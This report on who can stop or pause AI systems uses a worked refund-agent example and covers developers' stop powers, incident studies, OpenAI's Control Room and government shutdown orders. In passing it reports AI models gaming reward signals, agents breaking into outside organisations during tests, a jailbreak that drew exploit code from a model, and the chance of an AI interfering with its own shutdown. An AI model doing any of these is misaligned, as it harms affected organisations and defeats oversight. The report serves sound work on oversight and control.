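The retailer could charge both costs to the head of payments' bonus at the same rate, which would bring her break-even probability back to 26%. That works less well when the agent wrongly refuses customers, because their losses don't appear in anyone's accounts. The retailer could instead give the decision to risk staff, whose pay doesn't depend on the agent. But if their managers blame them for every missed fault and never for a needless pause, they will stop the agent too often. It is safer to let either side order a pause, but not to let the head of payments cancel one that risk staff have ordered. An executive can settle the disagreement within a few hours.

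Executives usually have even more money at stake in growth, so they should have to give written reasons that the board will see. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. After NASA objected, Thiokol staff held a private discussion in which a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, despite the engineers' advice. A seal in one of the boosters failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

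Thiokol's engineers could recommend against the Challenger launch but had no authority to stop it. If the launch had required the signature of an engineer who didn't report to Thiokol's managers, the managers would have had to persuade him because they couldn't have overruled him.

### How three developers divide the powers

AI developers face the same conflict on a larger scale, since many of their employees own shares in the company.

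OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

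| Power over a release | Who holds it at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call for a delay | Safety Advisory Group |
| Order a delay | Leadership, or the board's committee |
| Overrule the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
| Overrule leadership in order to delay | The board's committee |

The people who study the risks most closely can therefore only advise. The board's committee can delay a release, and it has been more independent since Altman left it in September 2024. But directors work part-time and learn about a model largely from the executives whose decisions they review. The committee can't delay a release if it hears about a dispute only afterward, so the Safety Advisory Group should report to the committee whenever leadership rejects the group's advice.

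These arrangements may change when OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework, as it has promised to do. Alongside that framework, the company uses a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its practices for the purposes of Californian and EU law.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed with a powerful model. Because the officer's agreement was necessary, the officer could block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. The two shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to Perez, Anthropic promises in version 3.4, from July 2026, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of three scenarios about competitors.

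Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Its February 2025 framework said corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the plan for responding to a dangerous capability. Perez finds that the April 2026 version's only response to a risk that remains unacceptable is to withhold the model from release.

He also finds that none of the three companies' frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. For OpenAI, this is partly a gap in documentation, since the company has rolled back a released model and has a separate 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. But an on-call engineer needs to know whether she can stop a run, and the long delay on 20 September 2026 suggests that OpenAI's staff weren't sure they could.

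Outsiders often can't tell who used these powers, or even that anyone did. Perez reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two interruptions it had not made public at the time. In February it had rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments.

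### Do organisations know how to stop their own systems?

Most companies that use AI have far less elaborate arrangements. In its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, ISACA, an association for IT professionals such as auditors and security specialists, asked how quickly respondents' organisations could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of 681 respondents in Europe, surveyed between 6 and 22 February, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

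In ISACA's (2026) worldwide survey of more than 3,400 people, 56% did not know how long it would take to stop an AI system, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. About four in five of those who gave a time thought an hour was enough.

The European figures do not support ISACA's suggestion that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The poll measured what respondents knew, and a privacy specialist may not know how quickly a colleague in operations could switch a system off. The question also concerned security incidents, which would not normally include an agent approving the wrong refunds. The respondents did not come from a random sample of companies, and ISACA benefits from alarming results because it sells training and qualifications in AI risk.

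ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process. If an auditor or a security specialist doesn't know whether a procedure exists, the clerk on duty probably doesn't either, and then the procedure won't help much when a system needs to be stopped overnight.

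In a survey of US bankers that Duffus and May cite, about 72% of the 230 respondents named either shutting down models or reporting AI failures to regulators as their weakest area.

One in five respondents to the ISACA poll, both in Europe and worldwide, did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm. Worldwide, 28% named the board or executives. A board that is accountable for a system still needs to give someone on duty the authority to stop it.

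### Why most AI incidents ended without a stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied 1,480 reports of harm by AI systems from the AI Incident Database. He used 80 to develop his method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether anything had stopped the system and, if not, whether anything could have. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

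| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but the legal authority for it was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology for it was missing | 126 | 10% |

Perez reports that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. In 52% of all incidents, there was no usable way to stop it. In another 28%, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, which is the failure that clear stop authority is meant to prevent.

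Institutions made most of the stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or other executive bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Automatic cut-offs stopped the system in the remaining 32.

#### How reliable is the coding?

In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on whether and how a system was stopped. They would often have agreed by chance, because most cases involved no stop. Perez reports a score of 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed in about 63% of cases by chance. In only 60% of cases did they agree on whether a stop was feasible, compared with about 41% by chance.

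Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower than one in five, but nobody knows by how much.

The study also applies its definition of a stop inconsistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the study counts this as a stop. In 2016 a shopping centre in California withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child. The study excludes this case because the harm was already over, although that was also true in the Uber case.

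The finding that legal authority was missing more often than technology depends heavily on one rule. The study automatically classed deepfakes and other AI-made fakes that spread through online platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that a duty to remove them was missing. Claude's explanations mention this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding those 331 cases would lower the legal share from 80% to 58%, and classing them as technical would lower it to 28%. When Perez reclassified only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, the legal share stayed at 68% or above.

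The models also classified a stop as possible in principle in all 1,213 incidents. That is hard to believe when a stranger makes a fake image on his own computer and posts it once, and it suggests that "possible" included almost anything a new law might have prevented.

The database leaves out most successful stops because journalists rarely write about a system that somebody switched off before it hurt anyone. We therefore can't infer much from the 80% figure about how often companies stop faulty systems in general. It is better evidence that, once an AI harm is serious enough to be reported, the system has usually kept running or the harm has already ended.

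The results for autonomous systems matter most to a company that runs an AI agent. Something stopped these systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for tools that don't act by themselves. But in 35 incidents a stop would have been possible and there was none, and in 30 of those the technology was missing. Naming a duty officer doesn't help if the engineers haven't built a way to stop the system. These results come from only 120 incidents with autonomous systems, many of them involving vehicles or robots, and autonomy was hard for the models to classify.

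### Stopping a model that belongs to someone else

The retailer licenses its model from a vendor, so it controls only part of the refund agent. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, including the processors and the power supply. Three groups matter most to the retailer:

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access to payments and customer records | The retailer | Its own switch, which works without the vendor |
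| The server that runs the agent's program | The retailer or a cloud company | An account with permission to shut the server down |
| The model and the servers it runs on | The vendor | A right to have the vendor cut off the retailer's account at any hour |

The retailer can stop bad refunds by cutting off the agent's access to payments. It should build the switch for this itself, even if the vendor offers one. But if the retailer buys the whole agent as a service, the vendor may control that access, and the retailer's head of payments may be able to do nothing except email the vendor.

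Duffus and May point out that a person inside the company has no real authority to stop a system if the contract never granted it. They recommend that a bank's contract require the vendor to report incidents promptly, provide information about the model and the data behind it, and pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI. The complaints matter because a vendor's system may communicate directly with the bank's customers. In debt collection, for example, the bank may never hear that a customer, often one already in distress, was treated unfairly.

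A contract for the refund agent should also settle some practical points:

- The duty officer can stop using the model at once, without the vendor's agreement and without a financial penalty.
- The vendor answers an emergency line day and night, and acts within a stated time.
- Both companies agree on who may issue a stop order and how to verify it, so that a fraudster can't close the refund desk with a phone call.
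- The vendor keeps its records of what the agent did, including after a stop.
- The vendor says how long a rollback takes to reach every copy, which Microsoft's internal AI standard already asks of its own developers, according to Perez.
- The vendor gives as much warning as it can before it withdraws a model.

The last point protects the retailer from a stop it didn't choose. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from all customers, three days after releasing it, because of a government order. The model wasn't available worldwide again until 1 July. A retailer that had built its refund agent on that model alone would have needed clerks to handle refunds for almost three weeks.

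The law doesn't always give deployers the means to carry out their duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez notes that such a company may lack both the information to judge this and the technical means to stop every part of the system. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, but doesn't specify their duties to each other when someone has to stop the system.

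A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which makes its own ability to stop the agent more important. If the vendor promises only to respond within four hours, a 20% fault will cost an extra $30,400 before anyone at the vendor has to act. The same fault will cost about $1,300 if the clerk on duty can cut off the agent's access to payments within ten minutes.

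## Kinds of stop, and the conditions for restarting

If a clerk cuts off the refund agent's access to payments, the agent can no longer send money, but it may still be telling customers that their refunds are on the way. A full pause would prevent that too, but it would also interrupt the agent's other work. Whoever orders a stop needs to know which activities will continue and what has to happen before the agent can restart.

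### From slowing down to shutting down

The retailer has seven ways to stop its agent, listed from mildest to most drastic. The figures assume that clerks take over whatever the agent no longer does.

| Stop | What it halts | What keeps running | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 400 of the 500 decisions an hour | The other 100, at the same error rate | 20 clerks ($1,600 an hour), or 400 more customers waiting each hour |
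| Require approval | Refunds above $400, until a clerk agrees | All smaller refunds | Half a clerk's time ($40 an hour) |
| Remove a permission | All new payments | Conversations, refusals and promises of payment | Up to 25 clerks ($2,000 an hour) |
| Restrict to some users | Claims from accounts less than a year old, if they make up 40% | Claims from older accounts | Ten clerks ($800 an hour) |
| Roll back | The current version | An earlier version, with its own faults | Any improvements since then |
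| Pause | All new decisions | Approved payments that the bank has not yet sent, and new requests | 25 clerks ($2,000 an hour) |
| Shut down | The agent, with no date for its return | The effects of its past decisions | A permanent replacement, such as 105 full-time clerks |

A stop that costs less than a pause is worth ordering on weaker evidence. One example is requiring a clerk to approve large refunds. Suppose 2% of claims are above $400 and average $600. These claims account for 15% of the money, but only ten arrive each hour, and a clerk can check them in half an hour. If she catches 80% of the bad ones, she prevents about $910 of the extra $7,600 an hour that a 20% fault would cost. At $40 an hour, the checks break even when the probability of a fault is 40/910, or about 4.4%, compared with 26% for a pause. A single alert is right about 7% of the time, so it justifies requiring approval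 for large refunds while clerks check a second sample.

Requiring clerks to approve every refund would be a poor choice. It would take 25 clerks, as many as pausing the agent would, and clerks who saw the agent's verdict would tend to agree with it.

The kind of stop also has to match the fault. Restricting the agent to older accounts works against fraudsters who open new ones, but doesn't help if someone has loaded last year's returns policy. A rollback helps only if the new version introduced the fault.

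In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to pile on caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. They also had to change the training tasks, because otherwise the model could have relearned the habits within days.

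Developers also build stops that affect only one task. Anthropic's new monitor for cybersecurity tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. With Astra, OpenAI lets its monitor pause a task that a ChatGPT user has started, and may then ask the user to review the action before continuing. A false alarm then causes little disruption, but the user probably wants the task finished, so she has a reason to approve the action.

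### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose the retailer's bank waits two hours before it sends each approved refund. Pausing the agent doesn't affect payments already waiting at the bank, so someone has to freeze those separately. With a 20% fault, the waiting payments would include 200 bad refunds worth $16,000. Clerks would need up to 50 hours, at a cost of $4,000, to check the last 1,000 decisions and cancel the bad payments. If the bank sent refunds immediately, the retailer would have to ask customers for the money back. This precaution has little downside, because few customers mind waiting two hours for a refund.

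New requests also keep arriving at 500 an hour. If the clerks take an hour to get started, 500 customers will be waiting. Twenty-five clerks can only keep up with new requests, so they can never clear that backlog, but 30 could clear it in five hours. Meanwhile, some customers will submit the same claim again, and the retailer may pay them twice.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations that run AI agents that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It added that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and recommended controls that can also quickly restrict network access and cut communications between the agent and its model. The NCSC will replace this interim advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges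 Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Each of these measures stops something the others may miss. Ending the agent's process doesn't stop other programs it has started or scheduled, such as a job set to run at midnight. Cutting the connection to the model prevents new decisions, but programs that don't need the model can keep running. Cutting network access keeps those programs from reaching other systems, but they can still delete files on their own machine.

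An agent's passwords and access keys may also keep working after it stops, so anyone who has copied them could still use them. The NCSC therefore recommends credentials that expire quickly. It also advises giving each agent its own identity and protecting the logs from changes, which makes it easier for staff to find out what the agent did.

Stopping an agent does not repair damage to someone else's systems or warn their owners. After an agent misbehaved on the live internet during a test, the UK AI Security Institute had to work with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

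Even a message confirming that a task has stopped can be wrong. On Microsoft's help forum, a user reported cancelling a job on the Azure OpenAI service, which a few minutes later listed the job as completed and supplied the full answer (Sanjeet and Bedhiafi, 2025). This is a single user's report, answered by a volunteer, but it suggests that staff should confirm a stop by checking for new decisions as well as reading the status on a screen.

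### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a way to cut research jobs off from its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks these jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Raj explains that each job has an identification number. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, and refuses its requests after a stop order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

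The refund agent makes about five decisions in 35 seconds. If a fault made 20% of its decisions wrong, about one of those five would be wrong, at a cost of $80. The retailer would therefore gain little from a faster switch and much more from shortening the time people take to decide.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after a stop order, though it gets no more output from the model. A program the model had already written and started could therefore keep copying files. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often staff have used it.

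If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. Each hour that the switch is down would cost the retailer $2,000 for clerks. Letting the agent run without a switch looks much cheaper, because a fault begins in only one hour per thousand and the expected extra loss is about $8.

That comparison assumes the switch fails by accident. An attacker might disable it just before causing a fault, so the two failures would not be independent. OpenAI has more reason to worry about this than the retailer. It also loses less if its research is stopped by mistake, because no customer is waiting. An AI system might also interfere with its own shutdown. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that OpenAI's head of hardware wants kill switches built into future infrastructure.

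### Fallbacks and drills

The retailer would fall back on its clerks, but clerks who haven't judged a refund for two years will be slow and make mistakes. To keep them all in practice, the retailer could send them 5% of claims even when the agent is working, and rotate the work among them. That is 25 claims an hour, a little more than one clerk can handle. The retailer also needs a plan for the days after Christmas, when requests double and a pause would require 50 clerks. If the fallback is a simple program, it shouldn't depend on the same model or vendor as the agent.

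An untested fallback may not work. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. Staff then discovered that none of their five backup and copying methods was working reliably. They recovered most of the data because a colleague happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier.

Alex Goryachev, a commentator on business technology, suggests that companies record when they last tested the whole shutdown procedure and how many minutes passed between the alert and the stopped agent. These are useful figures, but a drill should measure more than that. Suppose the retailer holds an unannounced drill at two on a Sunday morning, with these results:

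| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From the alert until the clerk responds | 4 minutes |
| From her response until she orders a pause | 11 minutes |
| From the order until the last copy stops making decisions | 2 minutes |
| From the order until the last payment leaves the bank | 2 hours |
| From the order until the clerks can handle 500 requests an hour | 3 hours |

The agent stopped 17 minutes after the alert, but nobody froze the payments at the bank, and 1,500 customers were waiting by the time the clerks could keep up with new requests. Fixing those two problems would help more than cutting the clerk's response time from four minutes to three. Staff could test the freeze safely by adding a one-cent payment to a company account and checking whether it goes out.

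Passing a few drills doesn't prove that a procedure is reliable. If a stop failed one time in four, the retailer would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Software should therefore test the switch every day on a spare copy of the agent, without involving clerks, while people rehearse the full procedure less often. Four one-hour drills a year would cost $8,000 in emergency cover. If they made the response to a 20% fault ten minutes faster, they would save about $11,000 a year.

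### What to check before restarting

After a day without bad refunds, people will want the agent back, although the errors may have stopped only because the agent did. Before it restarts, the retailer should require that:

1. Engineers can explain the fault and reproduce it in a test copy.
2. The repaired agent gives the right answer on the claims it got wrong.
3. Its error rate on new claims is back to normal.
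4. Staff have dealt with pending payments, duplicate claims and affected customers.

The second check is weak evidence by itself, because engineers designed the repair around those claims. But it turns an unexpected failure into a permanent test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Staff used those failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the misbehaviour behind its July incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to test whether the model will look for a forbidden one.

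For the third check, the retailer can run the repaired agent without letting it pay or answer anyone, and compare its decisions with the clerks'. The clerks already decide 500 claims an hour during a pause, so the comparison takes little extra work. The clerks shouldn't see the agent's decisions, and when the two disagree, someone has to find out which is right. If the retailer allows at most eight errors in 500 claims, an agent with the normal 1% error rate passes about 93% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate passes less than 4% of the time.

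The risk staff, who must agree to any restart after a red-level stop, should see these results directly, because the engineers who made the repair hope it worked.

#### All at once or in parts

A gradual restart of the refund agent may cost more than it saves. If the agent handles 5% of requests for the first four hours, the retailer still needs 24 clerks for the rest, at a total cost of almost $7,700. If the retailer instead restarts the agent fully and checks one decision every 72 seconds with the running score, it will detect a 20% fault after 27 minutes on average. By then the fault will have cost about $3,400 more than normal operation, so a full restart is cheaper even if the repair has failed.

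A gradual restart makes more sense when one mistake could do great damage or a fault would be hard to detect. A hospital could restart its scan-sorting system in one department while doctors continued to check every scan. The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first, when more people are watching, before letting them work at night or on weekends. The retailer could likewise restart its agent on Monday morning instead of Friday evening.

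The retailer should set a separate limit on how quickly it releases the backlog to a restarted agent. The agent might work through 1,500 waiting claims in a few minutes, and if the 20% fault were still there, the retailer would lose $24,000 before anyone had checked a sample.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted in summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, then restarted it in parts. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, which takes place in training environments made up of practice tasks.

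| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks; internal cybersecurity tests, briefly |
| **What had to change** | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that models behave as intended | Stronger isolation, real-time monitoring, and new rules for outside testers |
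| **How work resumed** | Job by job, with priority for safety research; the largest run on 28 August | Both kinds of tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
| **What remained stopped** | Some smaller experimental runs, on 1 September | Some high-risk environments, on 31 August |

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote that it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job which ones could safely resume. This let low-risk research continue while engineers moved other jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

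Anthropic set more specific conditions for cybersecurity tests. By default, a test must run without internet access, and testers must check this before every test. They should first have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision. They should also make sure the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task may look for a forbidden way around it. The monitor must end a test if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic said that some of the training environments that were still paused needed a manual review and others needed an improved monitor.

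#### What outsiders could verify

Almost everything in this comparison comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI gave a date for restarting its largest run, but TechSpot noted in August that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown began or when normal work would resume. Outsiders could not count the paused jobs or check that they had stayed paused. They could see that Astra's release came after the new safeguards were announced, but not how much the pause had delayed it.

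OpenAI also didn't show that it had met its own restart condition. On 18 August it said it was using smaller runs to gather evidence of good behaviour before starting the largest one. When it announced the restart, it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't report the results of the smaller runs. It did publish encouraging test results for Astra, but the large run was for future versions.

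The pause in Anthropic's outside tests was easier to verify than the pause in training, because the testers knew whether their own work had stopped and which rules they had to accept before resuming. Reuters reported that the tests had resumed, but it relied on Anthropic's statement. No outside group had similar knowledge of the training pause. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, but it was to cover the incidents, not whether training had paused as described.

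OpenAI improved its network isolation that summer, among other changes. The chatbot incident of 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, showed that the new restrictions still had a gap, though public accounts don't establish that it happened in the same run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed after the second pause.

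### How pressure to resume loosens thresholds

Replacing the refund agent costs the retailer $48,000 a day. After five days and $240,000, an error rate of 1.3% may look close enough to the normal 1%. If staff restart the agent and treat 1.3% as the new normal, they may accept 1.6% after the next stop. Two more such restarts would bring the error rate to 2.2%, above the directors' limit, even though nobody had accepted an increase of more than 0.3 percentage points at once. The retailer should therefore compare the error rate at each restart with the original 1%.

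Needless stops can also lead managers to raise the alert threshold. Suppose a manager responds to two of them by raising the number of errors that triggers the hourly alert from three to four, and then to five. The average time to detect a 3% fault rises from about five hours to two and a half days, and the extra loss from about $4,200 to almost $48,000. The change seems harmless because the alert still catches a 20% fault about 98% of the time.

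NASA made a similar mistake with more serious consequences. Foam had repeatedly broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launches without causing a disaster. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster rocket, but managers did not classify this as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight, and launches continued. In January 2003 another piece damaged Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that managers had been under pressure to keep to the schedule for building the International Space Station.

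A threshold can also loosen while the written rule stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones fast enough. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and required staff to repair and re-certify them before returning them to training. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It hasn't said why, but it is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

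Companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a threshold, since the first version may cause too many needless stops. They can also change a rule because of competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases was a change of policy. The middle of a stop is a bad time to change a rule for any reason, because each day of waiting costs money and the people deciding may be responsible for the delay.

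The retailer could write its restart conditions before a stop occurs and apply any looser version only to the next stop. Someone outside the payments department should approve the change after seeing how many faults the new threshold would have missed, as well as how many false alarms it would have avoided. With a cheaper fallback, the retailer could also afford to keep the agent off for longer while engineers finish the repair, since a pause costs $19,200 a day with the simple program and ten clerks instead of $48,000.

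## When a government can order a shutdown

If a company leaves a dangerous system running, a government official may be the only person left who can stop it. People debating whether governments should have a "kill switch" often confuse three legal powers.

A government can have three kinds of power over shutdowns. The first is to require that a system can be stopped. A law of this kind could make a retailer build an off switch for its refund agent, but the retailer would decide when to use it. The second is to require the operator to stop the system under stated conditions, such as when the operator has reason to think customers are in danger. The operator still judges whether those conditions hold. The third is to order a stop directly, so that an official makes that judgement. This power depends on the first, because an order will achieve little if the company cannot reach every copy of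 the system.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act contains all three powers. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the first two.

| Power | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Require that a system can be stopped | Article 14: providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves them in a safe state | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
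| Require the operator to stop it | Article 26: deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 20: providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | The same two dates |
| Order a stop to a system | Article 79: national authorities can order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system | 2 August 2026 |
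| Order a stop to a general-purpose model | Article 93: the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |

High-risk uses under the AI Act include hiring and credit scoring. If an employer's CV-screening software starts to reject every applicant over 50, the employer's duty under the Act to suspend it doesn't begin until December 2027, although discrimination law already applies. National authorities can act sooner, but most of the requirements they would enforce against high-risk systems don't apply yet either.

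Under Article 79, an authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to fix the problem. If the operator does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system. A refund agent with a 20% error rate would lose an extra $3.8 million in those three weeks, so the operator still needs a clerk who can pause the agent immediately.

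Article 93 describes the Commission's power as a "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request safety measures if its own evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may talk to the provider first and accept commitments instead. This procedure gives the provider a chance to correct mistakes about its model, but it would be hard to complete in a couple of days.

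The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but officials don't always need an AI law to stop a system. In the UK, for example, the CMA can direct a business to stop breaking consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It could use these powers if the agent kept refusing refunds that customers were legally owed.

### Two orders that took effect

California stopped a fleet of driverless taxis in 2023, and the US government forced two AI models offline in 2026.

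| | Cruise, October 2023 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian | Researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| **Legal basis** | State rules on permits for driverless cars | Federal export controls |
| **Speed** | 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect | Three days after the models' release, with effect within hours |
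| **Customers** | Lost driverless rides, but had other taxis | Lost both models worldwide, but had older ones |
| **End** | Cruise never regained its driverless permits | The government lifted the controls after 18 days |

#### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, which was meant to be the safe response. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

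Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had not told its officials about the dragging, and that they had learned of it from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video at such meetings, but had connection problems and did not point out what happened after the impact. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

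The DMV had clear legal power to stop Cruise's service because the company needed its permission to operate. It had tried a milder measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Stopping the service did the public little harm, since passengers could take another taxi. But the DMV was slow to act on the October crash, partly because the company knew more about it than the officials did.

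The order covered only California, but two days later Cruise itself stopped driverless service in every other city. It then recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing the cost and the competition. The suspension was only one cause of Cruise's end, but the company spent its last year trying to recover from it.

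#### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while a small number of approved partners used Mythos for cyber defence. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

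On 12 June, a letter from the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the letter a misunderstanding.

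The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter restricted foreigners from every country, although the regulation concerns particular ones.

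It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department's own export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreigner in the United States can receive an "export" if someone releases controlled technology to him. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because export rules don't treat releasing compiled software as releasing its source code, even though someone might be able to reconstruct that code.

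Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the letter's legal basis was at least plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would justify restricting those answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

No court had settled the question when the controls ended. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit by an American company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. The company sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "existential", and the models began to return a week later.

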